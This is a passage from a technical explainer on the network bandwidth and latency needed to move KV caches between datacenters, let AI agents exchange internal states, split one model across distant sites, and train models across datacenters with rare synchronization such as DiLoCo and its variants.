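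Dividing the size of the cache by the reading time gives the bandwidth at which sending and rebuilding take equally long, ignoring the delay. For this model, that bandwidth is about 2.6 Gb/s at 128,000 tokens. The researchers also measured MiniMax-M2.5, a smaller model in which every layer keeps keys and values for every token. With a 32,000-token input, it produced cache at 60 Gb/s on the same kind of machine, so sending that cache over a 5 Gb/s link would take 12 times as long as rebuilding it. In a simulation in *To Keep or Not to Keep* (2026), moving some parts of a cache nearly cancelled the benefit of not recomputing them, even at 50 Gb/s.

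### Moving caches between datacenters

Companies that serve models already move KV caches between machines. Answering a request has two phases. In prefill, the model reads the prompt and builds the cache, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, which depends more on how fast the accelerator can read memory. Different chips suit the two phases, so operators often run them on different machines and send the cache from one to the other. Because the cache is large, the two machines have usually been in the same datacenter.

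The Moonshot and Tsinghua researchers calculated how much bandwidth a prefill cluster of 512 H200 accelerators would need to send its caches elsewhere, with inputs of 32,000 tokens. MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3-235B, which both keep a full cache in every layer, would need 3.8 Tb/s and 2.1 Tb/s respectively. Ring-2.5-1T, a hybrid that keeps a full cache in only one layer out of eight, would need about 170 Gb/s despite having a trillion parameters. Longer inputs reduce the requirement further, because the time to read them grows faster than the cache.

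They then designed a system around their own hybrid model, with 32 H200 accelerators for prefill in one cluster and 64 weaker H20 accelerators in another, connected by a link of about 100 Gb/s. Requests with more than 19,400 new tokens, about half of the total, go to the first cluster for prefill, and the rest stay in the second. To avoid waiting, the first cluster sends each layer's cache while it computes the next layers. It also opens several connections at once and monitors packet loss.

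Traffic between the clusters averages 13 Gb/s, 13% of what the link can carry. The system handles 54% more requests than 96 H20 accelerators in one cluster, but most of this gain comes from its better chips. At equal cost, the gain is about 15%. These results come from a mathematical model that uses measured reading times and cache sizes. They are good evidence that the average traffic fits the link, but weaker evidence about what happens when many long requests arrive together.

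Such bursts are a problem on shared links. *Unified AI Gateway* (2026) points out that a long request can produce several gigabytes of cache, which may occupy a wide-area link for a long time and hold up smaller requests. Distance would add little delay. Even 35 ms would be hard to notice in the paper's system, where the first token of an answer takes 2.2 seconds on average.

Caches could also be worth moving when customers in different regions send the same long text, such as a popular set of instructions. Providers run separate clusters around the world, and according to *KVCompass* (2026), each keeps its own cache, so several clusters may compute the same cache. The paper proposes a worldwide directory of existing caches. *An Internet for the KV Cache* (2026) proposes future infrastructure in which caches move freely between regions and companies, and software decides each time whether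 to send, duplicate or recompute them. Neither paper is evidence that instances in different datacenters already share caches routinely.

### Models that exchange internal states

Other researchers use internal states for communication between AI agents, which are instances that carry out tasks over many steps. The survey *Beyond tokens* (2026) covers 18 such methods. Some send very little, and *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) summarises several of these. In CIPHER, the sender passes on a weighted average of the vectors for all the tokens it might have chosen, so the message also conveys the sender's uncertainty. In AC, the sender passes on the hidden state of its last token, and the receiver inserts it at the corresponding point in its own processing. For a model as wide as Llama-3-70B, the AC message is 16 kilobytes.

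Most methods use the KV cache. If both agents run the same model, the receiver can attach the sender's cache to its own. *Agent Primitives* (2026) explains that the agents must also number token positions in the same way, and that the receiver must renumber the attached entries so the two caches form one continuous sequence. *KVComm* (2025) applies the idea to two instances of one model, or to two models fine-tuned from the same original. It argues against sending hidden states and sends only selected parts of the cache.

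Models with different weights need a translator to share caches. In *Cache-to-Cache* (2025), a small neural network converts one model's cache into a form that another can use and merges the two. The pair was about 3–5% more accurate than when the models exchanged text, and 2.5 times faster on average. Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) reduced the translator from 956 megabytes to 13 in *Latent Cache Flow*. Their version sends a compressed summary of the information the receiver doesn't have yet, so the two models can start from different contexts. In early experiments, it was 8.5 times as fast as text.

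These are modest gains in accuracy for messages thousands of times larger than text. The gains in speed are larger, but they come mostly from not having to write text one token at a time, and a slow link can cancel them. Suppose the sender has a context of 10,000 tokens and can either write a 500-token summary or send its cache. At 100 tokens per second, the summary takes 5 seconds to write and almost no time to send. For Llama-3-70B, the cache is 3.3 GB, which takes 15 ms to send over a scale-out network but 5.3 seconds over the 5 Gb/s link. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the cache is 8.9 MB, which takes about 50 ms over the same link, so sending it is still much faster than writing the summary.

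Several groups are trying to send less data. The paper on key-layer communication introduces KITE, which sends the cache of only the layer that matters most for the task. In a model shaped like Llama-3-70B, this would reduce the message to 4 kilobytes per token. *KVMARK* (2026) mentions a method that keeps only 10–20% of the token positions. *Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a system that leaves out what the receiver has already inherited. It also describes one for hybrid models that sends their recurrent states along with the cache, which would be incomplete without them.

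The receiver cannot rebuild the cache from text if the sender reasoned without writing any. In LatentMAS, the sender reasons for a while in hidden states and the receiver gets the resulting cache, with no transcript to read instead. If future models do much of their reasoning this way, text will no longer be a complete record of what an instance has thought, and there will be a stronger case for sending internal states.

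### A million instances on one link

Steinhardt's forecast involves about a million copies. If that many instances in one datacenter shared a single 5 Gb/s link to another, each would get 5,000 bits per second, which is 128 times the rate of human speech. An instance needs only 1,700 bits per second to send 100 tokens per second, so all of them could write to the other site continuously at that rate.

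The instances could not send every token separately, however. An ordinary internet packet starts with a header containing at least 40 bytes of addresses and other information, almost 20 times the size of a token. An instance sending 100 packets a second would use 32,000 bits per second for the headers alone. If it sent its 100 tokens together once a second, it would need about 2,000 bits per second in total.

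Reading all this text would be much harder than sending it. At the speed measured for the trillion-parameter model, a machine with eight H200 accelerators reads about 17,000 tokens per second, enough to keep up with the output of roughly 170 instances. A single instance reading at that rate would fill a million-token context in about a minute. A population this large would therefore have to choose which instances read which text.

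Ready-made caches would spare the receivers most of the reading, but the link is far too slow for a million instances to exchange them often. If every instance generates 100 tokens per second and sends the corresponding data as it goes, 5 Gb/s is enough for

- the text of 2.9 million instances,
- the KV caches of 7,000 instances of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash,
- the hidden states, at one layer, of 380 instances of Llama-3-70B, or
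- the KV caches of 19 instances of Llama-3-70B.

If each of the million instances sent one complete cache of 128,000 tokens, the transfers would take about two days with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and about two years with Llama-3-70B. Sending a million adapters of 0.41 GB each would take about eight days.

A large company could use a much faster link. If it reserved all 250 Tb/s of Dunant, an undersea cable between two continents, each of the million instances would get 250 Mb/s. An instance running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash could send a 128,000-token cache in under 4 seconds, fast enough to share caches regularly. One running Llama-3-70B would need about 22 minutes. Sending a full set of a trillion weights would still take each instance nearly nine hours, which is far too slow for conversation.

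Large groups can work together through text with much less bandwidth. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 AI agents in an OpenAI test sent each other over 70,000 messages and files between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July 2026. That is roughly 60 per agent, or one every six seconds for the whole group. If the average item was a page of plain text, the traffic came to about 4,000 bits per second. Even if the average item was a megabyte, the traffic came to 1.2 Mb/s, 2% of the home upload speed in the table. The rate peaked on 11 July, but a home connection could have carried 50 times the average. METR found that the agents used these messages to coordinate projects involving dozens or hundreds of participants, and that they achieved things none could have achieved alone.

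## Running one model across distant datacenters

A large instance runs on several accelerators, so it depends on a network even when it works alone. How far apart the accelerators can be depends mostly on how the operator divides the model between them.

### Ways to divide a model

Each layer of a language model has two main steps. The attention step adds information from earlier tokens to each token, and the feed-forward step processes each token separately.

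**Tensor parallelism** splits the matrices inside every layer across accelerators. Each accelerator multiplies with its own part and gets a partial result, and the accelerators must add these results together before any of them can continue. They do this with an all-reduce, which combines numbers from many machines and gives every machine the result. Avesani and colleagues count two all-reduces per layer when a model processes text, and two more in training, when the error signal travels back through the layers. Each all-reduce covers the hidden states of all the tokens being processed. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026), a set of training slides, calls the method "chatty" and advises keeping it within one machine.

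**Expert parallelism** places the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different accelerators. Experts are alternative feed-forward networks within a layer, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 256 experts in most layers and picks 8. In every such layer, the token's hidden state has to travel to the chosen experts and the results have to come back. If half of the experts were in another datacenter and the router chose evenly, all eight would be in the token's own datacenter less than once in 250 times.

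**Pipeline parallelism** gives each machine or site a block of consecutive layers, called a stage. Each stage runs its layers, then sends one hidden state per token to the next. When the model generates text, the last stage must also send the chosen token back to the first, because the next token depends on it. In training, each stage after the first also sends the previous stage a gradient as large as the hidden states it received.

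A long text can also be split across accelerators, which is called context parallelism. Attention for each part needs the keys and values of the others, so the accelerators exchange these in every layer.

Operators usually combine several methods, with tensor parallelism inside a machine and pipeline parallelism between machines.

### An 80-layer model in two places

Suppose an operator divides an 80-layer model between two datacenters 1,000 km apart, so that a signal takes 5 ms each way. A hidden state contains 16,384 numbers of 2 bytes each. The calculations take 10 ms per token however the operator divides the model, so an instance running entirely in one datacenter would generate about 100 tokens per second.

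With tensor parallelism, both sites can send their partial results at the same moment, so an all-reduce takes at least one crossing. The delay per token is

80 layers × 2 all-reduces × 5 ms = 800 ms

The instance would generate 1.2 tokens per second. More bandwidth would hardly help, because each site sends only about 52 Mb/s at that speed. Expert parallelism would be just as slow if every layer sent data to a remote expert, since 80 round trips of 10 ms also take 0.8 seconds per token.

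With pipeline parallelism, the first 40 layers run at one site and the last 40 at the other. The hidden state crosses once and the finished token comes back, which adds 10 ms. The instance would write 50 tokens per second. Even infinitely fast accelerators could not exceed 100 over this link, and at that speed the hidden states would need

16,384 × 2 bytes × 8 bits × 100 per second ≈ 26 Mb/s

That is less than half of the home upload speed of 60 Mb/s.

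The table shows the speed of one instance at several distances. The first two rows use the shortest possible delay, and the third uses the measured delay between Virginia and California.

| Distance between the two halves | One-way delay | Tensor parallelism | Two-stage pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 0.5 ms | 11 tokens/s | 91 tokens/s |
| 1,000 km | 5 ms | 1.2 tokens/s | 50 tokens/s |
| Virginia to California | 35 ms | 0.18 tokens/s | 12.5 tokens/s |

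A pipeline keeps this advantage only if few of its stage boundaries fall between datacenters. If four stages alternated between the two sites, each token would need four crossings instead of two.

When the model reads a prompt, it can process all the tokens in one pass, and the delay counts once per pass, so the amount of data matters more. For a 10,000-token prompt, the pipeline would send 328 MB, which takes half a second at 5 Gb/s. Tensor parallelism would send 52 GB in each direction, which takes 84 seconds.

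### Keeping the accelerators busy

In the two-stage pipeline, each site computes for 5 ms and then waits 15 ms for the token to return, so with a single request the accelerators would be idle three quarters of the time. The operator can fill the gaps by rotating through four groups of requests, so that each site always has one group to compute. The two sites together then produce as many tokens as they would with no delay between them.

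Each instance still writes only 50 tokens per second, because it must finish one token before starting the next. Batching also works for tensor parallelism in principle, but the operator would need about 81 groups in rotation, whose KV caches would all take up memory while they waited, and each instance would still write only 1.2 tokens per second. Traffic also grows with the number of requests. A pipeline running a thousand instances, each writing 50 tokens per second, would need 13 Gb/s.

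Speculative decoding can make a single instance faster. A small model guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the large model accepts four tokens per pass on average, those four share one 10 ms delay. But the hidden states of the rejected guesses also have to cross the link. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a version that discards unlikely guesses early, using LLaMA-30B, a model from 2023. This version raised total output by 12.5% on a 45 Gb/s network, but lowered it from 95 to 75 tokens per second at 250 Mb/s.

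### Tests over the internet

Volunteers and researchers without a datacenter have the most reason to split a model over long distances. Petals, a system built for this purpose, lets people contribute GPUs over the internet. Each server holds a block of consecutive layers, and the user's computer finds a chain of servers that covers the whole model. The user's computer also records what it sent to each server, so that a replacement can rebuild the cache if a server disconnects.

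Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023), in *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*, measured how Petals performs on slower networks. Running Llama 2 70B on three GPUs with a round trip under 5 ms, it generated 2.29 tokens per second. Cutting the bandwidth from 1 Gb/s to 100 Mb/s made no difference. Raising the round trip to 100 ms lowered the speed to 1.57 tokens per second, adding 0.2 seconds per token. Four one-way trips of 50 ms, from the user through three servers and back, would add the same amount. Tensor parallelism, which requires communication in each of the model's 80 layers, would have added 8 seconds per token at the same latency.

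More servers made the delay worse. With BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, on 12 virtual servers, the same change in delay cut the speed from 1.24 to 0.57 tokens per second. In a test on real connections, BLOOM ran on 14 servers in Europe and North America and generated 0.83 tokens per second. The same servers could process 179 tokens of input text per second when they received many sequences at once.

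Borzunov and colleagues compared Petals mainly with offloading, in which one GPU repeatedly loads parts of the model from ordinary memory. Petals, which runs the model over a network, was several times faster, though both methods were slow. The hardware and models are now old, and only the 14-server test used real long-distance links.

Chen and colleagues extended Petals into a system called BloomBee. They split LLaMA-30B across GPUs in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania, with links of 331 and 76.5 Mb/s, and processed 32 requests at once. Communication took 56.6% of the time, compared with 17.8% in a datacenter with 45 Gb/s links. Each boundary carried only 416 kilobytes per step, but as accelerators have become faster, the computation they could have done during even that wait has grown.

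BloomBee reduces the wait by splitting the 32 requests into smaller groups, so that one group's data travels while the GPUs process the next. It also compresses the hidden states without changing any values, which cuts the data by about a quarter. On GPUs in California, New Jersey and Canada, it produced 108 tokens per second, or 3.4 for each request, compared with a total of 89 for Petals. Chen and colleagues say they aim for high total output in work that nobody is waiting for, such as processing large sets of documents. Most of their slow links were throttled connections inside one cluster, and the largest model they tested had 65 billion parameters. One of the researchers is affiliated with Yotta Labs, which sells computing for AI.

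### Sending fewer activations

Pluralis Research, a company that trains models over the internet, has tried to greatly compress the messages between pipeline stages. This is harder than compressing the gradients that complete copies of the model exchange in data-parallel training, where errors can partly average out across the copies. In a pipeline, each stage works on the previous stage's output, so an error passes through all the remaining layers and may grow.

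Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025), in *Subspace Networks*, a Pluralis paper also known as *Protocol Models*, avoid this error by changing how the model learns. A hidden state is a running total, which starts with a list of numbers for the token and to which every layer adds its output. They restrict the weights so that all the layers' additions lie in one small subspace, meaning that a short list of coordinates can describe them exactly. The sender calculates

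z = (x − e) × U

where x is the hidden state, e is a fixed part that depends only on the token and its position, and U is a matrix that both sites have. The receiver recovers the hidden state from

x = z × U<sup>T</sup> + e

In their main tests, x has 4,096 numbers and z has 40, so the sender transmits about 1% of the original data.

With compression, a model of about 2 billion parameters processed 592 tokens per second while training over simulated 80 Mb/s links, almost the same as the 603 of an ordinary model on 100 Gb/s links. Without compression, the slow links allowed only 36 tokens per second. An 8-billion-parameter model, also using compression, was then trained on 64 GPUs in four regions across North America, Europe and Asia, over real connections of 60 to 350 Mb/s. It trained as fast as in a single region, whereas an uncompressed version was 13 times slower. The GPUs were L4s, which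 are slow by datacenter standards. Faster accelerators would finish their calculations sooner and need more bandwidth to stay busy.

Compression does not reduce delay. In the 80-layer example, it would cut the pipeline's traffic from 26 Mb/s to about 0.26 Mb/s, but each token would still be delayed by 10 ms. The 8-billion-parameter model had 32 stages, with neighbouring stages always in different regions. Training could hide the delay by processing many tokens together, but an instance writing text through the same stages would need 32 crossings between regions for each token, which would take 1.6 seconds at 50 ms per crossing.

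Researchers disagree about whether the compression harms the model. Ramasinghe and colleagues found no loss in a 640-million-parameter model trained on the same amount of text as an uncompressed one. But in *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs*, Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) combined the method with infrequent synchronization between copies of a 512-million-parameter model, and the model got worse. Its loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by 3.8% when compression removed 87.5% of the data and by 8.1% when it removed 99%. Leaving half of the copies uncompressed made the damage slightly smaller.

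Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky (2026), in *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism*, also found that quality fell sharply as compression increased. Their own method, which lets each boundary learn its own subspace instead of imposing one on the whole model, came within 1% of uncompressed performance. Their models had 150 million to 1 billion parameters. The two critical studies are not fully independent, because Janson and Belilovsky worked on both, and Janson and colleagues have an interest in promoting their competing method.

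Pluralis has also compressed the keys and values that machines exchange in context parallelism. In *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training*, Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues (2026) first train briefly without compression to find a suitable subspace. Each machine then adjusts the subspace slightly for its part of the text and sends only the coordinates. They report cutting the data exchanged by over 95% and training on texts of more than 100,000 tokens as quickly with 300 Mb/s links as with 100 Gb/s links. The largest models tested had about a billion parameters, and the results are for training, where delay matters less than in generating text.

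*Agora* (2026) describes a later public run, Pluralis-8B, which used a version of the pipeline compression across seven stages and trained for 40 days in May and June 2026. According to Pluralis' *What is Agora?*, it processed 532 billion tokens. During the run, Pluralis reported that the GPUs achieved 20.5% of their peak arithmetic speed, about half the 40% it gave as a datacenter reference. Pluralis supplied 92% of the computing power, so the run is weak evidence about how well a network of independent volunteers would work.

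Cruz's *Orion-100B*, an announcement from the company Macrocosmos, claims that a much larger pipeline, with 100 billion parameters in 16 stages, reached roughly 65% of the training speed of a comparable datacenter. This was an early run, so it is evidence about speed rather than the quality of a finished model.

### Why separate instances can be farther apart

Suppose an instance of the 80-layer model writes a 500-token message for another instance 1,000 km away. If the sender runs entirely in one datacenter, writing the message takes 5 seconds and delivering it takes 5 ms. If the sender runs across both sites with pipeline parallelism, writing takes 10 seconds. With tensor parallelism, it takes almost 7 minutes.

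Distance therefore matters far more between the parts of one instance than between separate instances. Two instances can each write hundreds of tokens before they need a reply, but the parts of a divided instance must communicate for every token, and tensor parallelism requires them to communicate 160 times per token. Moving a KV cache from a prefill cluster to a decode cluster is much easier than dividing every layer, because the cache crosses the link only once per request.

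A company with two datacenters seldom has to divide an instance between them. The trillion-parameter model that Moonshot AI measured ran on eight H200 accelerators, so such a company can run complete instances at both sites and let them exchange text. Dividing an instance over a long distance makes sense mainly when no single site has enough accelerators to hold the model, as with the home and university GPUs that Petals combines.

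## Training in separate places with rare synchronization

A company can train one model in several datacenters by keeping a complete copy of the weights in each. Each datacenter trains its copy on a different part of the data, and the datacenters periodically combine their changes. Hinton and Steinhardt have this kind of exchange in mind. The messages are very large, but researchers have found that the datacenters need to send them only rarely.

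### Exchanging a gradient at every step

A learner is a group of accelerators in one place that trains its own copy of the model. In ordinary data-parallel training, the learners average their gradients with an all-reduce at every step and apply the same update to their weights, so the copies stay identical. Apart from rounding, the result is the same as if one machine had processed the whole batch. But each learner has to send a full gradient, about as large as the model, at every step.

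Learners often carry out the all-reduce in a ring. Each passes pieces of the gradient to its neighbour, first to add them up and then to distribute the totals. The number of bits each learner sends per step is

2 × (M − 1) / M × N × b

where M is the number of learners, N is the number of weights and b is the number of bits per weight. With two learners, each sends one full gradient. With eight, each sends 1.75 times as much, and the factor never exceeds 2.

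Epoch AI applies the upper limit of 2 to DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. With 63 million tokens per batch, training takes about 235,000 steps. At 32 bits per weight, times 2, each learner sends 43 trillion bits per step. Sending one step's data would take 8 days over a home connection. The table extends this calculation to faster links and includes only the time spent sending data.

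| Link used by one learner | Time per step | Time for all steps |
|---|---|---|
| Home upload, 60 Mb/s | 8 days | about 5,000 years |
| 5 Gb/s | 2.4 hours | 64 years |
| One wavelength of light, 800 Gb/s | 54 seconds | 146 days |
| Whole fibre pair, 25 Tb/s | 1.7 seconds | 5 days |

Limited bandwidth therefore rules out data-parallel training over the internet, but not over a company's own fibre. Delay is still a problem on private fibre, because in a ring of eight learners the pieces make 14 hops one after another. At 35 ms per hop, this adds about half a second to every step, however much bandwidth the links have. A fault at one site also stops all the others.

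### DiLoCo

In *DiLoCo* ("Distributed Low-Communication", 2023), Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed that learners train independently for hundreds of steps before they communicate. The method adapts federated learning, which engineers developed to train a shared model on many phones without collecting their data.

The learners repeat the following round until training ends:

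1. All learners start from the same shared weights, θ.
2. Each learner m takes H ordinary training steps on its own data and ends with weights θ<sub>m</sub>.
3. Each learner calculates its outer gradient, Δ<sub>m</sub> = θ − θ<sub>m</sub>.
4. An all-reduce averages the outer gradients: Δ = (Δ<sub>1</sub> + … + Δ<sub>M</sub>) / M.
5. The learners use the average to update the shared weights, in what is known as the outer step.

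An outer gradient is the total change from H training steps, with the sign reversed. Subtracting it from the shared weights moves them towards the weights the learner reached. The simplest outer step subtracts the average exactly, which gives the average of all the learners' weights. Douillard and colleagues got better results with Nesterov momentum, which also takes earlier rounds into account:

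v ← μ × v + Δ

θ ← θ − η × (Δ + μ × v)

Here v is a running total of past outer gradients that starts at zero, μ sets how slowly old gradients fade, and η, the outer learning rate, scales the step. The experiments used μ = 0.9 and η = 0.7.

Suppose a shared weight is 1.00 and two learners move it to 0.90 and 0.94. Their outer gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. Simple averaging would set the weight to 0.92. With momentum, the momentum term v becomes 0.08 and the step is 0.7 × (0.08 + 0.072) = 0.106, so the new weight is 0.894. If the average is 0.08 again in the next round, the step grows to 0.152. Momentum therefore speeds up changes that the learners make repeatedly.

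Within a round, the learners use AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models. AdamW stores two running averages for every weight, but each learner keeps these locally, so the message contains only one number per weight.

In the main experiment, Douillard and colleagues first trained a model of 150 million weights in the usual way for 24,000 steps. Eight learners then trained it for another 64,000 steps, synchronizing every 500. They measured the result by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. DiLoCo reached 15.02, compared with 15.30 for data-parallel training with the same amount of data and computation. The learners communicated 500 times less because they sent the same amount of data each time, but only once every 500 steps.

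Compared with a single learner, DiLoCo saved time but used data and computation less efficiently. A single learner reached 16.23 in the same 64,000 steps, so adding the other seven helped a good deal. But when the single learner trained for eight times as many steps, and so used as much data as the eight learners together, it did better than DiLoCo, reaching 14.72.

Synchronizing every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%. Lost messages also had a small effect. When each learner had a 50% chance of missing any given synchronization, in which case it continued from its own weights, perplexity rose by 2.1%, even though the learners were training on different kinds of text.

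Rare synchronization makes delay almost irrelevant. If a step takes one second and the learners synchronize every 500 steps, the half second that the ring of eight needs for its hops adds 0.1% to the training time. Bandwidth remains a problem because all the data crosses the link at once. For a model with 12 billion weights at 16 bits each, two learners would each send 192 Gb. Sending this in one burst over a 2 Gb/s link would take 96 seconds, while the accelerators sat idle. Spreading it over 500 seconds would require less than 0.4 Gb/s.

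### Spreading out the traffic

Streaming DiLoCo removes most of this wait. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) divides the model into fragments of three layers each. A learner still synchronizes each fragment every H steps, but it synchronizes different fragments at different times. With two fragments and H = 100, it might synchronize the first at steps 100 and 200 and the second at steps 150 and 250. A model with 24 layers has eight fragments, so its largest burst is an eighth of DiLoCo's.

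The learners also continue training while a fragment is on its way. By the time the new shared version arrives, a learner has changed its own version a little further, so it mixes the two:

θ<sub>new</sub> = α × θ<sub>own</sub> + (1 − α) × θ<sub>shared</sub>

With α = 0.5, both versions count equally. In tests on a model with 500 million weights, waiting up to 10 steps for a fragment raised the loss by less than 0.2%. Douillard and colleagues recommend waiting no more than 5 steps, since waiting longer hardly reduces idle time further.

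Their last modification is to send the change in each weight as a 4-bit number. One bit gives the sign and the other three choose among eight sizes, each twice the one before, so the number gives only the approximate change. The recipients convert the numbers to 32 bits before adding them, so that the addition causes no further rounding errors. Douillard and colleagues found no loss of quality from the 4-bit format, whereas replacing some of the changes with zeros clearly reduced quality.

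Douillard and colleagues compared the complete streaming method with data-parallel training on a model with a billion weights, using two learners and H = 100. After 250 billion tokens, both methods had a loss of 2.45. The streaming method sent 400 times less data, because it synchronized each weight 100 times less often and used a quarter of the bits. They calculate that a run of 25 billion tokens needs 0.67 hours for computation alone. On a 1 Gb/s link, they estimate that the whole run would take 0.88 hours with the streaming method and 109 hours with data-parallel training.

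The paper lists the traffic for that run as 441 terabytes with data-parallel training and 1.10 terabytes with the new method. The unit should probably be terabits, because 441 terabytes would take about 980 hours to send at 1 Gb/s. The ratio of 400 is correct in either unit.

Larger models don't necessarily need faster links. In a simulation by Douillard and colleagues, links of 1 to 5 Gb/s were enough for learners to spend 95% of their time computing, whether the model had 1 billion, 10 billion or 100 billion weights. Data-parallel training needed about 100, 200 and 300 Gb/s for the same three sizes. A larger model produces larger messages, but each step also takes longer to compute, which leaves more time to send them.

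The savings in traffic require some extra memory. In data-parallel training, a learner stores three numbers per weight: the weight and AdamW's two averages. DiLoCo adds the last shared weight and its momentum, making five. Streaming DiLoCo can keep most of the additional numbers in ordinary computer memory and load them one fragment at a time. For a model with 100 billion weights, Douillard and colleagues estimate that this raises accelerator memory use by only 2%.

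### Removing the wait for other learners

In both versions, every learner must take part in each synchronization, so one slow or broken learner can hold up the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research, April 2026) removed this requirement.

In the new method, learners communicate through a central synchronizer, a program that runs on ordinary processors and holds the shared weights. After every step, each learner reports how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed. When a fragment is due, the synchronizer collects it from the learners that have reported, averages the changes, takes the outer step and sends the result back. The learners keep training throughout, and each replaces its copy of the fragment when the new version arrives.

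The synchronizer waits only for a minimum number of learners, called the quorum. In most of the experiments the quorum was one. The synchronizer then allows a short grace window for others to report, which uses time left over before the learners need the result:

spare time = τ × step time − (time to reach the quorum + time to synchronize)

Here τ is the number of steps a learner can take while it waits for a fragment. If τ = 2 and each step takes one second, the learner has 2 seconds. If reaching the quorum takes 0.2 seconds and synchronizing takes 1 second, 0.8 seconds are left, and the grace window could take up most of that.

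Learners that have done more work since the last synchronization count for more in the average. Each learner's share is proportional to

tokens × (tokens / steps)

The first factor rewards a learner for processing more data. The second favours large batches, which give more reliable gradients.

Decoupled DiLoCo shows the benefit of the grace window in a test that mixed two types of accelerator running at different speeds. With a quorum of one and no grace window, the synchronizer often used only one learner's work, and the model averaged 51.4% on text benchmarks and 25.7% on image benchmarks. With the window, the model scored 55.3% and 37.0%. Waiting for all eight learners gave similar scores, 54.4% and 37.6%, but the accelerators did useful work only 84% of the time.

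Most of the experiments divided the model into 24 fragments and synchronized one at every step. As an illustration, 12 billion weights at 4 bits each come to 48 Gb, so 24 equal fragments would contain 2 Gb each:

12,000,000,000 × 4 / 24 = 2,000,000,000 bits

A 2 Gb/s link would carry one fragment in a second, so two sites could keep up with one-second steps, whereas data-parallel training at 16 bits would need to send 192 Gb per step. If eight sites exchanged fragments in a ring, each would send 3.5 Gb per step. Real fragments vary more in size because the table that turns tokens into numbers forms a large fragment of its own.

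Adding a learner during training takes more bandwidth than keeping it synchronized. The new learner needs a recent copy of the weights and AdamW's two averages, which it gets from another learner. In the 12-billion-weight example, these would total 576 Gb at 16 bits per number. Decoupled DiLoCo allows at most 24 steps for this transfer before the other learners have to wait. With one-second steps, the link would need to carry 24 Gb/s to avoid a pause, 12 times the rate needed to send the fragments.

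### Bandwidth and quality in controlled tests

The Decoupled DiLoCo paper simulated training a model with 5 billion weights across eight datacenters, with one second of computation per step. To keep the accelerators computing 95% of the time, data-parallel training needed 198 Gb/s, while Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84 Gb/s with 4-bit messages and 3.3 Gb/s with 16-bit messages. With five seconds of computation per step, the requirements fell to 40 Gb/s for data-parallel training and 0.17 Gb/s for Decoupled DiLoCo with 4-bit messages.

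The figure of 0.84 Gb/s may be too low. Splitting 5 billion weights at 4 bits into 24 equal fragments and sending one per second around a ring of eight sites produces about 1.5 Gb/s of steady traffic. The simulation may not account for overlapping transfers sharing the link. Even 1.5 Gb/s would be less than 1% of what data-parallel training needed. In a real run with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, synchronization fitted within the computing time.

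To test quality, the team trained a 5-billion-weight model on a trillion tokens with eight learners and frequent simulated failures. It averaged 64.2% on 14 text and image benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for a data-parallel model trained without failures. Scores on individual benchmarks differed by up to a few points in either direction, so the difference in the averages could easily be chance.

The team also claims equal quality for models with up to 9 billion weights, but its results support this better for text than for images. These runs were shorter, with 72 billion tokens for the 5-billion-weight model and 141 billion for the 9-billion-weight one. Decoupled DiLoCo scored 0.3 and 0.2 percentage points higher on text, but 2.1 and 0.9 points lower on images. The smaller model scored lower on all seven image benchmarks and the larger on six of them, so chance is a less convincing explanation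 for the image gap.

Longer training may close the gap. The 5-billion-weight model trained on a trillion tokens showed no disadvantage on images. A 2-billion-weight model was 0.6 points behind on images after 26 billion tokens, but 1.5 points ahead after 1.3 trillion. Companies usually train models of this size on trillions of tokens, so the longer runs are more representative of normal practice.

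The 5-billion-weight models also went through brief post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and solve problems. Without simulated failures, Decoupled DiLoCo led 35.4% to 23.8% on school mathematics but trailed 18.6% to 21.4% on a test of knowledge. The team notes that in 2025 Acker and colleagues found their version of DiLoCo worse than data-parallel training, even before post-training. Good results therefore seem to depend on careful tuning, and most of the favourable evidence comes from the Google researchers who developed the method.

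### Training through failures

Decoupled DiLoCo's main purpose is to keep training going when hardware fails. If each accelerator fails once a year on average, a cluster of 1.2 million has a failure every 26 seconds. The Decoupled DiLoCo paper simulated such clusters and measured goodput, the share of accelerator time that goes into useful training steps.

| Method | 150,000 accelerators | 1.2 million | 2.4 million |
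|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel, no elasticity | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| Elastic data-parallel | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 learners | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 learners | 99% | 93% | 86% |

Elastic training can drop a broken group of accelerators and continue with the others, but the whole cluster has to stop while it reorganizes. With separate learners, only the affected one stops. According to the team, a system with M learners achieves about the same goodput as a single cluster with 1/M as many accelerators. In the table, eight learners with 1.2 million accelerators in total have the same goodput as an elastic cluster of 150,000.

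The team chose the failure rate arbitrarily and used only thousands of real accelerators. To model failures in a much larger cluster, it reduced the data in a step whenever a simulated group of accelerators failed. The results are good evidence that the method can cope with missing learners, but they are not enough to predict the exact goodput of a real cluster with a million accelerators.

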